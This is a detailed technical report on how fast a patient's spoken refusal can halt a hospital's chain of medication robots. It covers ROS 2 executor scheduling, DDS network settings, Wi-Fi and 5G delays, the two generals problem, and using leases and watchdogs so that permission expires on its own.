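In the largest test, each goal took about 2.2 milliseconds without the monitor and 22 with it, a tenfold slowdown. If the monitor added the same 20 milliseconds to a ten-second arm movement, the movement would take 0.2% longer. A real movement would produce more feedback, though, and the monitor checks every message. Lengthening the list from 2 numbers to 20 raised the median added time from 5.45 to 16.80 milliseconds per action, or about 0.6 milliseconds for each extra number. At that rate, the monitor would do about 60 milliseconds of work during a ten-second movement with ten progress reports a second, which is less than 1% of the movement's duration.

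For a halt signal, the total matters less than the delay to that one message. A cancel request passes through the oracle twice, on the way to the server and on the way back. On these figures that should take a few milliseconds, well within the tablet budget. But all the relays in one monitor share a single connection to the oracle, so each message has to wait for those ahead of it. If a hundred progress reports from other tasks were ahead of the cancel request, at 0.6 milliseconds each, it would wait 60 milliseconds. The benchmark can't show how likely that is, because the client always waited for one goal to finish before sending the next. Paltrinieri and Ferrando leave simultaneous goals, cancellation and server failures to future experiments.

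## How long can a cancel request wait inside the software?

After a cancel request reaches the bedside robot's computer, it waits until a program there processes it. This wait is the fourth stage of the halt time. In ROS 2, its length depends mainly on the executor, the part of a program that decides which waiting task runs next.

The program does its work in callbacks, which are functions that run when something happens, such as a message arriving or a timer running out. One callback answers cancel requests, and another, which takes far longer to run, finds the patient's mouth in a camera image. If both share one thread, which runs one callback at a time, a cancel request may have to wait until the image callback finishes.

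### How the executor chooses what to run

In *Response-Time Analysis of ROS 2 Processing Chains under Reservation-Based Scheduling* (2019), Casini, Blaß and colleagues worked out how the executor behaves by reading its source code, then checked their account on a test program whose callbacks each ran for half a second. The executor matched none of the schedulers that theorists had already analysed.

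The default, single-threaded executor repeats three steps:

1. At a polling point, it collects the callbacks that are ready to run, with at most one run of each.
2. It runs them one after another in a fixed order. This period is the processing window.
3. When none are left, it polls again.

Callbacks run in order of type: timers, topic messages, service requests, service replies and then everything else. Within a type, they run in the order the program registered them. Urgency doesn't affect the order. A cancel request is a service request, so it has to wait for every timer and topic message in the same window.

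The executor also never interrupts a callback. If a request arrives one millisecond after a polling point, it waits until the window ends, even if the remaining callbacks have lower priority. If three cancel requests for the same server are waiting, the executor takes one per window, starting with the oldest.

According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these rules apply to the versions from Foxy (2020) to Iron. In earlier versions, timers did not have to wait for a polling point, and the later Jazzy release moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival. An engineer who proves a limit for one release would have to check it again after an upgrade.

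### The same request behind a long computation and a short one

*Anytime ROS 2* (Teper, Kuhse and colleagues, 2026) shows how these rules can delay a cancellation, using an example in which one thread has three jobs. A computation takes five time units, a control task takes one unit and is due every three units, and handling a cancel request takes one unit. The computation has the highest priority and the cancel request the lowest. The request arrives at time 1.

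| Time | Computation in one piece | Computation in one-unit segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Executor polls and starts the computation | Executor polls and runs the first segment |
| 1 | Cancel request arrives | Cancel request arrives; control task runs |
| 2 | Computation still running | Executor polls, finds the request and runs the second segment |
| 3 | Computation still running | Executor starts on the request |
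| 4 | Computation still running | Request finished, 3 units after it arrived |
| 5 | Control task runs | |
| 6 | Executor polls, finds the request and starts the computation again | |
| 11 | Control task runs | |
| 12 | Executor starts on the request | |
| 13 | Request finished, 12 units after it arrived | |

The unsplit computation delays the request twice, because the executor has to finish the current window and then run the computation again in the next one. It also makes the control task miss two runs. If a timer comes due several times before the executor can run it, ROS 2 runs it once and drops the rest.

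Suppose the bedside robot handles cancel requests on the same thread that analyses its camera images, and each image takes 200 milliseconds (an illustrative figure). A request that arrives just after a polling point may wait 200 milliseconds for the current image and another 200 for the next one. That uses 400 of the 450 milliseconds left in the tablet budget. If the arm's code then checks for a cancellation only every 100 milliseconds, the robot can miss its deadline before the request has crossed a network. Splitting the image analysis into 10-millisecond segments reduces the wait on that thread to about 20 milliseconds.

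Both figures apply when the computation is ready again at every polling point and ranks ahead of the request, the other callbacks take almost no time, and the operating system never gives the processor to another program. They also apply to a single waiting cancel request. Each earlier request to the same server would add another 200 milliseconds in the unsplit case.

The ranking assumption is the easiest to change. Teper and colleagues start each segment with a guard condition, an internal program signal that ranks below service requests. If a cancel request and the next segment are both ready at a polling point, the request should go first, which would cut the wait to about one segment.

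Splitting a computation may make it finish later, because other callbacks can run at every break. It also requires a computation that divides naturally, such as a planner that improves its path step by step or a neural network that works layer by layer. A developer who calls someone else's 200-millisecond function can't pause it halfway without rewriting it.

### Measured delays

Teper and colleagues tested path planning and object detection on an Nvidia Orin NX, a small computer for robots. Their planner used RRT*, which grows a tree of possible paths from random points and keeps improving the best path for as long as it runs. On maps of a depot and a warehouse, a client requested a path every 500 milliseconds and cancelled each request after 200 milliseconds. Segment length ranged from 1 to 4,096 planning steps.

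With a single-threaded executor, the cancellation delay grew with the size of the segment. With two threads it stayed low and almost constant, because one thread could read the request while the other was planning. The largest segments sometimes took more than 200 milliseconds each. Very small ones wasted time, since the program spent more of it switching between tasks than planning. (The paper also puts its overhead below 1% of computing time in every experiment, which is hard to square with that result unless the two statements count different things.)

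A further test added a timer to the same executor. The timer was due to run every 100 milliseconds and needed 10 milliseconds of work each time. With one thread and segments of 4,096 steps, about 25% of the timer's runs never happened. At 1,024 steps about 4% were missed, and at 256 or fewer none were. With two threads, no runs were missed at any segment size. If the bedside robot used such a timer to check whether its goal was canceling, it could miss a quarter of the checks while it was planning.

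The delay in these tests runs from sending the cancel request to receiving the final result. It includes work that doesn't help to stop the arm, such as extracting the best path found so far, and it leaves out braking. Client and server also ran on the same board, so the results can't show how the delay grows when one robot passes a cancellation to another, which the hospital needs to know.

The object detector was a version of YOLO, a widely used neural network, with exits between its 22 layers so that it could stop early. The client cancelled the search once the network reported a traffic light with an estimated accuracy of at least 80%. Teper and colleagues report the total running time but not the cancellation delay. Stopping early did not make the search quicker than running the full network. Splitting the network into one-layer segments made the search much slower, because the program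 had to compute a set of detections after each segment.

### Waiting for a graphics processor

YOLO runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which normally finishes any block of work it has started. In the synchronous version of Teper and colleagues' detector, the executor's thread does nothing until the GPU finishes, so a cancel request has to wait too. In the asynchronous version, the GPU signals when the block is done, and the thread is free to read the request in the meantime. The robot can then start braking immediately and discard the GPU's result when it arrives.

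Sharing a GPU can also delay the halt signal before any cancel request exists. Suppose the software that recognises the word "no" runs on the same GPU as the model that moves the arm. If the model has just started a block of work that takes 80 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), speech recognition may have to wait that long before it can begin.

ROS 2 has no built-in way to decide which task uses the GPU first. The survey by Casini and colleagues describes two additions that provide one. ROSGM lets developers choose a policy, such as giving one task exclusive use or letting more important work interrupt. PAAM sends all requests through one server that ranks them by the importance of the task, and in its developers' tests it cut the delay for critical tasks by up to 91%. On the bedside robot, recognising a refusal should probably rank above everything the arm's model does.

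### A second thread does not always help

The planning tests suggest using more threads, but a ROS 2 developer also has to tell the executor which callbacks may run at the same time by sorting them into callback groups. By default, all of a node's callbacks belong to one group and run one at a time. If a developer switches to four threads without changing the groups, a cancel request may still have to wait for the camera image.

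*Canceling queued action goals*, a post by a developer using the name märve (2022), may describe a case of this. The developer's server accepted several goals and worked through them in turn. When märve cancelled the second goal during the first, the code that should have answered the request did not run, and the server still carried out the second goal. This is one report about an older release, and its cause is unconfirmed. On a ward, the equivalent would be a robot giving a patient her second tablet even though she refused it while the robot was giving her the first.

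Using more threads can even remove the upper limit on the wait. According to the survey, the multi-threaded executor refreshes its collection of ready callbacks more often than the single-threaded one. New high-priority callbacks can then keep running ahead of a low-priority one already waiting in the same group, so a cancel request that shares a group with a few busy timers might never run. Researchers have designed a fix and proved that it works, but a developer can also avoid the problem by giving cancel requests their own group.

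### Proving a limit for the whole chain

To prove an upper limit on the wait, engineers use response-time analysis, which calculates the longest time a callback can take from becoming ready to finishing. In their 2019 paper, Casini and colleagues start with three facts about the program:

- The worst-case execution time of each callback, which is the longest it can run without interruption.
- How often each callback can become ready. A timer with a period of 100 milliseconds can do so at most three times in any 250.
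- How much processor time the operating system guarantees to the executor.

The next step is to look for the worst possible arrangement of work around each callback, including lower-priority work that entered the window first. The simplest version of the analysis adds up the limits of all the callbacks in the chain. Delays in one callback make the next one's start times less regular, so the calculation is repeated until the numbers stop changing.

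Processor time matters because the executor's thread competes with every other program on the computer. On Linux, an engineer can reserve Q milliseconds for it in every period of P. The thread might receive its share at the very start of one period and at the very end of the next, so it can go without for as long as

longest gap = 2(P − Q)

With 4 milliseconds reserved in every 10 (illustrative figures), the gap can reach 12 milliseconds. The 20 milliseconds of work ahead of a cancel request would then take up to 56 milliseconds, and the 400 milliseconds of work in the unsplit computation would take up to just over a second. A thread with its own processor core and the highest priority has no such gaps, so a dedicated core is a sensible choice for the program that stops the arm.

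The same method extends to several executors. *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors* (2024) gives the limit for a chain as

R = (R₁ + δ₁) + (R₂ + δ₂) + … + Rₙ

where Rᵢ is the limit for the part of the chain on executor i, and δᵢ is the longest time a message takes to reach the next executor. Suppose the nurse, pharmacy and bedside robots each have a 200-millisecond computation in the way, and each message takes up to 10 milliseconds. The cancellation could take 3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.22 seconds. At 0.5 m/s the arm would travel 0.61 m in that time, slightly more than the whole clearance, and reach the patient before it began to brake. With 10-millisecond segments on all three robots, the total falls to 0.08 seconds.

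If only the bedside robot's computation were split, a cancel request could still wait 0.84 seconds, which is far too long. Every manufacturer in the chain therefore has to keep its callbacks short.

### What the proofs take for granted

Later analyses have produced tighter limits and covered more kinds of program. The 2026 survey compares 12 methods. Seven leave out the time the middleware takes to deliver messages, and four leave out the operating system. Only three include both, and all three apply to single-threaded executors.

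Teper and colleagues were the first to analyze actions in this way. They follow a cancellation through five callbacks: the client sends the request, the server receives it, the client asks for the result, the server sends it and the client receives it. The limit is the sum of the five response times. The bedside robot can begin to stop after the second callback, but the pharmacy robot receives the outcome only after all five. Teper and colleagues give a formula for the sum but don't calculate it for their planner.

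All these proofs need a worst-case execution time, or something close to it, which nobody knows for much robot software. A planner, for example, may need more time in a cluttered room than in any test. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (Bell, Teper and colleagues, 2025) also excludes callbacks that start new threads or wait for input, because either could add a delay that the analysis does not count.

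The usual analysis also assumes that the callbacks, their priorities and the connections between them are fixed, but in a delegation chain they may not be. If the nurse robot chooses a pharmacy robot only when the patient needs her medicine, engineers cannot have analysed that chain in advance unless the hospital has approved every combination of robots it might use.

Repeated cancel requests are a smaller problem. The proof only holds if they have a maximum rate, but a frightened patient may say "stop" six times in two seconds. The robot should act on the first "stop" and merge the rest into the same request.

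If the numbers are unknown, a program can estimate them as it runs. The survey describes ROS-Llama, which measures a robot's callbacks, adjusts their share of the processor and sacrifices less important work when the processor is overloaded. On a small wheeled robot, it controlled delays better than Linux's ordinary scheduler. It helps keep a busy robot responsive, but its estimates don't guarantee a maximum delay.

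### What newer executors change

*Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) points out that the default executor is so unusual that standard real-time scheduling theory does not apply to it. ROS 2 gained an alternative, the events executor, in 2023. Bell and colleagues explain that it queues every event in order of arrival and checks for new events after each callback. A cancel request no longer has to wait for the end of a window, but the executor still doesn't interrupt a running callback.

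A shared queue can also lengthen the wait. Suppose a camera sends an image every 150 milliseconds, the robot takes 200 milliseconds to process each one, and the middleware keeps every unread image. After a minute, 400 images have arrived and the robot has processed 300. A cancel request would join the queue behind the remaining 100 and wait 20 seconds. With the default executor, which takes only one image per window, the request would wait at most about 0.4 seconds. Keeping only the latest image should prevent most of this backlog.

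The Lyrical release added a new version, the EventsCBGExecutor, which can use several threads. The ROS 2 release notes, *Lyrical Luth* (2026), report that it uses 10 to 15% less processor time than the older executors. This leaves more time for other work but does not guarantee a maximum delay, and there seems to be no published timing analysis of the new executor yet. In a later forum post, *Proposal*, a ROS 2 developer says that the maintainers want to deal with unlimited queue growth before they make the executor the default. In tests before the release, described in *State of the Events Executors*, its memory use also kept climbing during ten-minute runs of actions, which is a concern for a bedside robot that has to work all day.

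Some researchers replace the queue with one that sorts callbacks by priority, so a cancel request could go ahead of everything except the callback already running. Others give each callback its own thread and let Linux interrupt one to run another. The table compares the longest waits for the illustrative computation, assuming there is no backlog and nothing else takes noticeable time.

| Arrangement | 200 ms in one piece | 10 ms segments |
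|---|---|---|
| Default executor, computation ranks above the request | About 400 ms | About 20 ms |
| Default executor, computation ranks below the request | About 200 ms | About 10 ms |
| Events executor, by order of arrival or by priority | About 200 ms | About 10 ms |
| Second thread, with a separate callback group | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Executor that can interrupt callbacks | Close to zero | Close to zero |

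A second thread is the most practical choice for a hospital because it requires only standard ROS 2. Much of the research software, including the code for one interruptible executor written for Foxy, targets old releases. Bell and colleagues' design requires the middleware to deliver the newest message first, which is not yet a standard feature.

### Motions the robot has already planned

Even a cancel request that doesn't have to wait may not stop an arm controlled by a learned model. Many such models produce a short sequence of motions at once. The robot carries out that sequence while the model computes the next one, so the arm doesn't have to pause each time the model runs.

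Suppose, for illustration, that each sequence holds 50 motions and the robot carries out 50 a second. If the patient's refusal stops the model just after it has delivered a sequence, the arm still has almost a second of motion left. At 0.5 m/s, it could travel nearly half a metre in that time, and one of the remaining motions may open the gripper.

The program that sends motions to the motors therefore has to empty the queue itself when the halt signal arrives and send a braking movement instead, because some motor controllers keep following their last speed command for a while if they receive nothing new. This program should run in its own thread so that a slow model can't delay it. The "projection" check that Lee and colleagues propose for the middleware could block any motion that still got through.

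If the model is in the middle of a computation when the queue is emptied, it may finish 100 milliseconds later and fill the queue again, and the arm would start to move after it had stopped. To prevent this, the developer can label each sequence with its goal's identifier and discard any sequence whose goal is canceling or has ended.

Shorter sequences reduce leftover motion, but the queue must hold enough to keep the arm moving while the model computes the next sequence. If that takes 100 milliseconds, the queue needs at least 100 milliseconds of motion, or the arm will stop and start. At 0.5 m/s, that minimum is 5 cm of travel, which could fit within the tablet budget even if the robot failed to clear the queue.

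The robot should not save the remaining motions for later either. If the patient changes her mind and accepts the tablet, the model has to start again from a new camera image, because the old motions lead to where her mouth was when she refused.

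## Can the network deliver the halt signal in time?

Even if every program in the chain responds quickly, the halt signal has to travel between the robots, usually over Wi-Fi. For example, engineers might give the network 0.20 seconds of the 0.45 seconds left in the tablet budget and keep the rest for software and motors.

### What the DDS settings do to a halt message

The table shows how DDS quality-of-service settings affect a halt message, based on the definitions in the ROS 2 documentation's *Quality of Service settings*.

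| Setting | What it controls | Effect on a halt message |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Best effort" sends once; "reliable" resends lost messages | A reliable halt may still arrive too late |
| History | How many messages the sender keeps | Newer messages can replace a halt that has not arrived yet |
| Durability | Whether a receiver that connects late gets earlier messages | A robot that restarts can still receive the halt if both sides choose "transient local" |
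| Lifespan | The age at which a message expires | An expired halt disappears without warning |
| Deadline | The longest expected gap between messages | A program can learn of a gap, but nothing arrives sooner |
| Liveliness | How long a sender may be silent before the system treats it as lost | A program can learn that the sender has gone, if someone has set a time limit |

The deadline setting limits the gap between messages, not the time each one takes to travel. A halt topic may carry only one message a day, so a deadline of 0.20 seconds would trigger missed-deadline reports almost constantly, whether or not the halt arrived in time.

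Lifespan suits data that loses its value with age, such as camera images. Even a late halt is useful, so developers should leave lifespan unset for halt messages, which usually means the messages never expire.

By default, a sender keeps the last ten messages on a topic. If the halt signal shared a topic with speed commands sent 100 times a second (an illustrative rate), newer commands would replace it within 0.1 seconds, and DDS could no longer resend it. The halt signal therefore needs its own topic.

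The settings on the two robots must also be compatible. If the nurse robot offers "best effort" and the bedside robot requires "reliable", ROS 2 never connects them, and no halt signal can get through. ROS 2's standard libraries log a warning by default, but a program can act on the mismatch only if its developers wrote code to handle it. A hospital that buys robots from several manufacturers should test their compatibility before the robots reach the ward.

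### Why "reliable" does not mean "on time"

DDS normally sends messages over UDP, a basic internet protocol that doesn't check whether packets arrive. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2*, describe how DDS recovers a lost message:

1. The sender publishes the message and keeps a copy.
2. It later sends a "heartbeat" giving the number of its latest message.
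3. The receiver replies with an "AckNack", which lists anything missing.
4. The sender resends the missing messages.

If the bedside robot misses a halt, it cannot request it again until a heartbeat arrives. In Fast DDS, the ROS 2 default, the heartbeat period is 3 seconds by default (ROS documentation's *Struct WriterTimes*). RTI's *DDS_RtpsReliableWriterProtocol_t Struct Reference* gives the same default for another DDS product. Lee, Park and colleagues explain that heartbeats stop once the receiver has acknowledged everything, and the next one comes a full period after a new message. A halt topic is nearly always quiet, so after a lost halt the robot would wait the full 3 seconds for a heartbeat. The receiver then waits 5 milliseconds before replying (ROS documentation's *Class ReaderTimes*), and the sender waits another 5 milliseconds before resending.

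With these defaults, a halt signal sent with reliable delivery is no more likely to arrive within 0.20 seconds than one sent with best-effort delivery. RTI says its software can also attach a heartbeat to a data message, but if the network loses that packet, the heartbeat is lost too.

A shorter heartbeat period helps. If each packet has an independent probability p of arriving, the probability that the halt is still missing after k heartbeats is

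P(missing) = (1 − p)(1 − p³)ᵏ

The term is p³ because the heartbeat, the reply and the resent message must all arrive. With p = 0.9 and a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds, there is time for three attempts within 0.20 seconds, and about one halt in 500 would still miss the deadline. Sending several copies without waiting for a reply would be better. With four copies sent 10 milliseconds apart, all four would go missing only once in 10,000 times.

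Losing one packet in ten is unusually bad. In a quiet laboratory at night, Lee, Park and colleagues lost fewer than one Wi-Fi packet in 1,000. But losses on a ward are unlikely to be independent. For example, a robot that rolls into a steel lift may lose every packet for several seconds. The probability in the formula also stays above zero however many heartbeats the sender transmits, so the "reliable" setting puts no upper limit on the delay.

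### A halt stuck behind camera images

Suppose the nurse robot sends 30 camera images a second, each 231 kilobytes, over the ward's Wi-Fi. Its developer has set DDS to "reliable" and to keep every image. The robot loses its connection for one second in a doorway and stores about 7 megabytes of images. When the connection returns, DDS sends them all at once. At that moment the patient says no to the nurse robot, which sends a halt directly to the bedside robot.

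*Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical speed of 5 GHz Wi-Fi at 60 to 80 megabits a second. At that speed, the stored images take 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to send. The table uses the 0.9-second figure and assumes that the halt signal has to wait until the images have been sent.

| Time after the nurse robot sends the halt | What happens |
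|---|---|
| 0 s | The halt joins the queue behind the images |
| 0.45 s | The arm's last chance to start braking passes |
| 0.9 s | The halt leaves the queue, but the crowded network loses it; the arm reaches the patient |
| 3.0 s | The nurse robot sends the first heartbeat |
| 3.01 s | The bedside robot has replied, and the nurse robot resends the halt |
| 6.0 s | The nurse robot sends another heartbeat if the halt is still missing |

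The queue alone makes the halt miss its deadline, even if the network doesn't lose it.

Large images also increase the traffic when packets go missing. DDS sends data in pieces of up to 64 kilobytes, and the network splits each piece into 44 packets. If one packet is lost, DDS has to resend all 44. Lee, Kim and colleagues derive the total traffic as

R(sent) = R(published) / (1 − p²(1 − pᴺ))

where N is the number of packets in each piece. With 10% packet loss and N = 44, the robot sends about five times as much data as it publishes. If each piece fits into one packet, it sends only about 9% more.

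The bedside robot could instead watch for the nurse robot to go silent, but a topic's liveliness limit is usually infinite by default. DDS also checks whether whole programs are still connected. In an example from RTI, a program sends an announcement every 15 seconds and the other side checks every 5 seconds. The allowed silence would have to exceed 15 seconds, or working programs would appear disconnected.

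The "automatic" liveliness setting has another weakness: any message from a node counts as a sign of life for all its publishers. If the halt code froze while the same node kept sending images, the halt publisher would still appear to be working. With the "manual by topic" setting, the halt code has to send its own signs of life. A robot could then use a much shorter time limit as a watchdog and stop if none arrives before the limit expires.

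The simplest fix is to send camera images as best effort, so that DDS doesn't resend old ones. When images must be delivered reliably, Lee, Kim and colleagues recommend making each piece small enough for one packet, limiting the number of stored messages and sending heartbeats at twice the publishing rate. The heartbeat rule can't be applied to a halt, which has no regular publishing rate, and they leave such irregular messages to future work. Controlling the camera traffic would still keep the queue ahead of the halt short.

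### What researchers have measured

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested Fast DDS between two laptops on Wi-Fi, with messages of 32 to 512 kilobytes sent 30 times a second. In *Performance Comparison of ROS2 Middlewares for Multi-robot Mesh Networks in Planetary Exploration*, Chovet, Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a mesh network, in which robots relay data for one another. One rover drove behind buildings while sending 1 to 64 kilobytes every half second.

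The cellular figures come from remote driving. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) timed commands to a vehicle, and *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) timed live video from a vehicle. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), operators steered a guidewire with a ROS 2 robot over local, simulated and real long-distance connections.

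| Connection and load | Typical delay | Spread or longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi, default settings, 256 KB, no added loss | 34 ms average | Standard deviation 58 ms |
| Wi-Fi, default settings, 32 KB, 1% packet loss | Over 3.3 s average | About one message a second arrived, instead of 30 |
| Wi-Fi, improved settings, 256 KB, 20% packet loss | 44 ms average | Standard deviation 19 ms |
| Moving mesh, 1–64 KB | Lowest with Zenoh for small messages | Up to 50 s with Fast DDS |
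| 5G, driving commands | 10 ms average in the network, 306 ms from command to motion | Not reported |
| 5G, live video | 202 ms average from camera to screen | Some above 300 ms |
| Guidewire robot, commands | Medians from 8 to 392 ms, depending on the connection | Not reported |

None of these results establishes an upper limit on how long a halt signal takes to arrive. In the first row, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some messages must have taken far longer than 34 milliseconds. The guidewire operators reached their target in 53 of 54 attempts, so people can evidently work with such delays. But half the commands took longer than the median of 392 milliseconds, and the tablet budget allows only 200 milliseconds for the network.

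The 5G network accounted for about 3% of the driving commands' total delay, so a faster radio would have made little difference to when the vehicle moved.

Zenoh, the main alternative to DDS, generally did better on poor connections. In Chovet and colleagues' tests, it kept the rover reachable for longer when messages were small, as a halt signal would be, and did about as well as Cyclone DDS when they were large. The connection still disappeared between 60 and 90 seconds into the runs while the mesh rearranged itself, and it took 136 attempts to complete 105 runs. *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) also found Zenoh best on Wi-Fi and 4G, but Cyclone DDS had the shortest delays on Ethernet.

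Another option is to switch to TCP, an internet protocol that resends lost data automatically. Fast DDS has a TCP mode. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' tests, this mode coped with 1% packet loss, but at 20% loss, fewer than one message a second arrived.

### Limits built into the middleware

Better settings can't remove every problem. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 studies, argues that several of them come from the basic design. (One of its four authors works on Zenoh.)

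ROS 2 hides from each program where the others run and how data reaches them, so DDS has no information about the state of the network. It responds the same way whether a packet was lost by chance or because the network is full. Resending packets on a full network adds traffic, which causes more losses and more resending.

A developer also cannot make a halt urgent just by choosing a DDS setting. The survey found that these settings do not reach the operating system's scheduler or the network's priority controls. DDS has a priority setting, but the standard treats it as a hint. Zenoh does let developers give messages priority and choose whether a congested path may drop a message. Developers should not allow a halt message to be dropped.

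Adding robots increases delay and packet loss because each DDS program has to discover all the others. In one wireless experiment that the survey cites, the delay rose from about 5.5 milliseconds with 5 nodes to 1,309 milliseconds with 20. With 25 nodes, the network lost about 95% of packets. A central discovery server or a Zenoh router can reduce discovery traffic, but programs that send all their data through a single router lose contact with each other if it fails.

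### Time-sensitive networking and low-latency 5G

Time-sensitive networking (TSN) is a set of standards that can cap delays over Ethernet cables. The devices share a clock, and the switches reserve regular time slots for urgent data. If the halt signal has a slot every millisecond, for example, it waits about a millisecond at most to enter the network, however many camera images use the same cable. TSN can also send copies of the signal along separate routes and discard the duplicates, so one broken cable doesn't delay it.

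These limits hold only if every switch on the route supports the schedule and the sender stays within its agreed amount of traffic. TSN could connect the computers inside the bedside robot, or link the ward's wireless access points to a hospital server. Its Ethernet guarantees do not cover the ordinary Wi-Fi link between an access point and a moving robot.

Low-latency 5G is meant for that last stretch. It uses very short transmission slots, can reserve radio capacity in advance and can send data more than once. A design target for 5G is to deliver a 32-byte packet across the radio link within 1 millisecond, with a success rate of 99.999%. At one halt a day, that would mean one late message in about 270 years. The target applies only under adequate radio conditions, which a robot in a lift may not have, and it excludes delays in the software at both ends and in the network beyond the base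 station.

A hospital could combine the two technologies to get short, predictable delays on its own site. But if an outside company controls the pharmacy robot from a server in another city, the hospital can't reserve time slots on the company's switches or on the public internet between them. According to the survey, there is no standard way to carry quality-of-service requirements from end to end across wide-area networks. Each site may have a proven limit on delay, but the whole route doesn't, because the connection between the sites has no such limit.

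The halt signal's route from the patient to the bedside robot should therefore stay inside the room and, if possible, inside the robot. The hospital could still use a long-distance connection to send the signal to the pharmacy robot, which has minutes to stop before anyone receives its next dose.

### Can both robots be certain that they agreed to stop?

If the nurse robot sends the bedside robot a halt signal and receives no reply, the network may have lost either the signal or the reply, and the nurse robot can't determine which. Even when the reply arrives, the bedside robot can't detect that unless the nurse robot sends a confirmation, and the nurse robot then can't detect whether the confirmation arrived.

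Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy army. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will be destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture.

No fixed number of messages can guarantee that the two generals act together if the enemy might capture any messenger. Suppose a plan could guarantee it, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he does the same thing either way. Because the plan guarantees that they act together, the other general must also do the same thing with or without that message. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no shorter plan would work. Without any messages, the generals can't agree on a new attack at all.

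Sending more messages can make a failure very unlikely, but it can't guarantee that both sides reach the same decision. This is true of any middleware if the connection may lose every message.

Stopping the tablet doesn't require a joint decision, as the attack in the two generals problem does, because a bedside robot that stops alone only delays a tablet. It should stop as soon as it receives the halt signal and then reply, without waiting for confirmation that the nurse robot received the reply. It can also stop when it has received no messages for too long. In both cases it acts safely whatever information the nurse robot has. To restart, however, it needs to receive a message giving fresh consent, and if that message is lost, it should stay where it is.

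Stopping together matters more when two robots are lifting a patient between them. If, for example, they raise her at 5 centimetres a second and one stops half a second before the other, one side of her body ends up 2.5 centimetres higher. If the second robot never receives the halt signal, the tilt keeps growing. A single controller wired to both robots would avoid sending the halt over a wireless link. Each robot could also measure the tilt and stop lifting when it exceeds a set limit, even if no signal arrives.

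## Can permission run out on its own if no message arrives?

A halt signal works only if it arrives, and no wireless network can guarantee that. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by letting the bedside robot move only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. If the patient refuses, the system stops renewing the permission, and the robot stops when the last permission expires. A lost connection or a crashed program also stops the robot, because either one ends the renewals.

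The system should still send a halt signal, because the signal will usually arrive before the permission expires. The expiry limits how long the robot can continue if the signal doesn't arrive.

### Where leases come from

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for shared files. A workstation keeps a local copy of a file to avoid fetching it every time, but someone may change the original. The server therefore grants the workstation a lease of, say, 10 seconds, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

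The server can determine that the lease has ended without receiving a reply, which avoids part of the two generals problem. For example, a nurse robot that receives no reply can still calculate when the bedside robot's permission ended. The bedside robot's arm still needs time to brake after that.

A lease lasts less time for the robot that receives it than for the one that grants it. In Gray and Cheriton's model, the usable time is

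t(usable) = max(0, t(lease) − t(message) − ε)

where t(message) is the time the lease takes to arrive and ε is an allowance for differences between the two clocks. With a 120-millisecond lease, a 20-millisecond message and a 5-millisecond allowance (illustrative figures), the robot can use 95 milliseconds.

It is dangerous if the clock runs fast on the machine that grants the lease or slow on the machine that holds it. In both cases, the lease expires on the granting machine while the other machine is still using it. The opposite faults end the lease early, which on a ward would mean a needless stop. The clocks don't have to show the same time if they run at nearly the same rate, because the message can then give the lease's duration instead of its end time.

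Gray and Cheriton calculated that 10-second leases on files would keep a server's load within 5% of its load with leases that never expire. The tablet budget allows only 0.45 seconds between recognising a refusal and braking, so the arm needs a much shorter lease and far more renewals. The pharmacy robot has minutes to stop, so it could use a 10-second lease.

Leases also help after a crash. A server that restarts must honour the leases it granted earlier, but it only has to remember the length of the longest one and wait that long. A pharmacy robot that had lost its record of the tablet goal could do the same. By the end of the wait, the bedside robot's permission would have expired without the pharmacy robot having to identify the goal.

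### What does a renewal prove?

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop unless something resets it in time. Together they detect when messages stop, but a heartbeat doesn't show whether the patient still consents. If the nurse robot keeps sending heartbeats after the patient says no, the bedside robot's watchdog never triggers.

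For consent, the renewals have to depend on the patient's permission. The program that listens for refusals could send the renewals and stop when it detects a refusal or its microphone fails. But a renewal would show only that the program has not detected a refusal, so renewals would continue if the patient's "no" was too quiet for the microphone. A hold-to-run switch gives stronger evidence of permission because the patient renews it herself by holding the switch down.

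*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes why the watchdog's location matters. The team drove two robotic rubbish bins around New York plazas by remote control, with hidden operators who had to hold down a button to keep a robot moving. In early tests, the motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received, so a robot that went out of range just before a "stop" command drove on. The operators' software could not stop it without a connection.

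As a remedy, the researchers put a watchdog on the motor controller board that shut down the motors after one second without a command. A watchdog there still works if everything above it fails, whereas one inside an ordinary ROS 2 program can freeze along with that program.

The stop button on the rescue robot *Athena* uses three radio links to make false alarms less likely. It sends its state 20 times a second over two short-range links and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range radio. The robot cuts motor power only when no message has arrived on any of the three links for 300 milliseconds.

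In their switching tests, the developers timed how long the power took to come back on, partly because the silence cut-off could have interfered with timing a stop. The tests therefore do not measure how quickly the robot stops when messages stop arriving. The delay averaged 249 milliseconds with LoRa alone and 33 or less with all three radios on. The longest delay on LoRa was 268 milliseconds.

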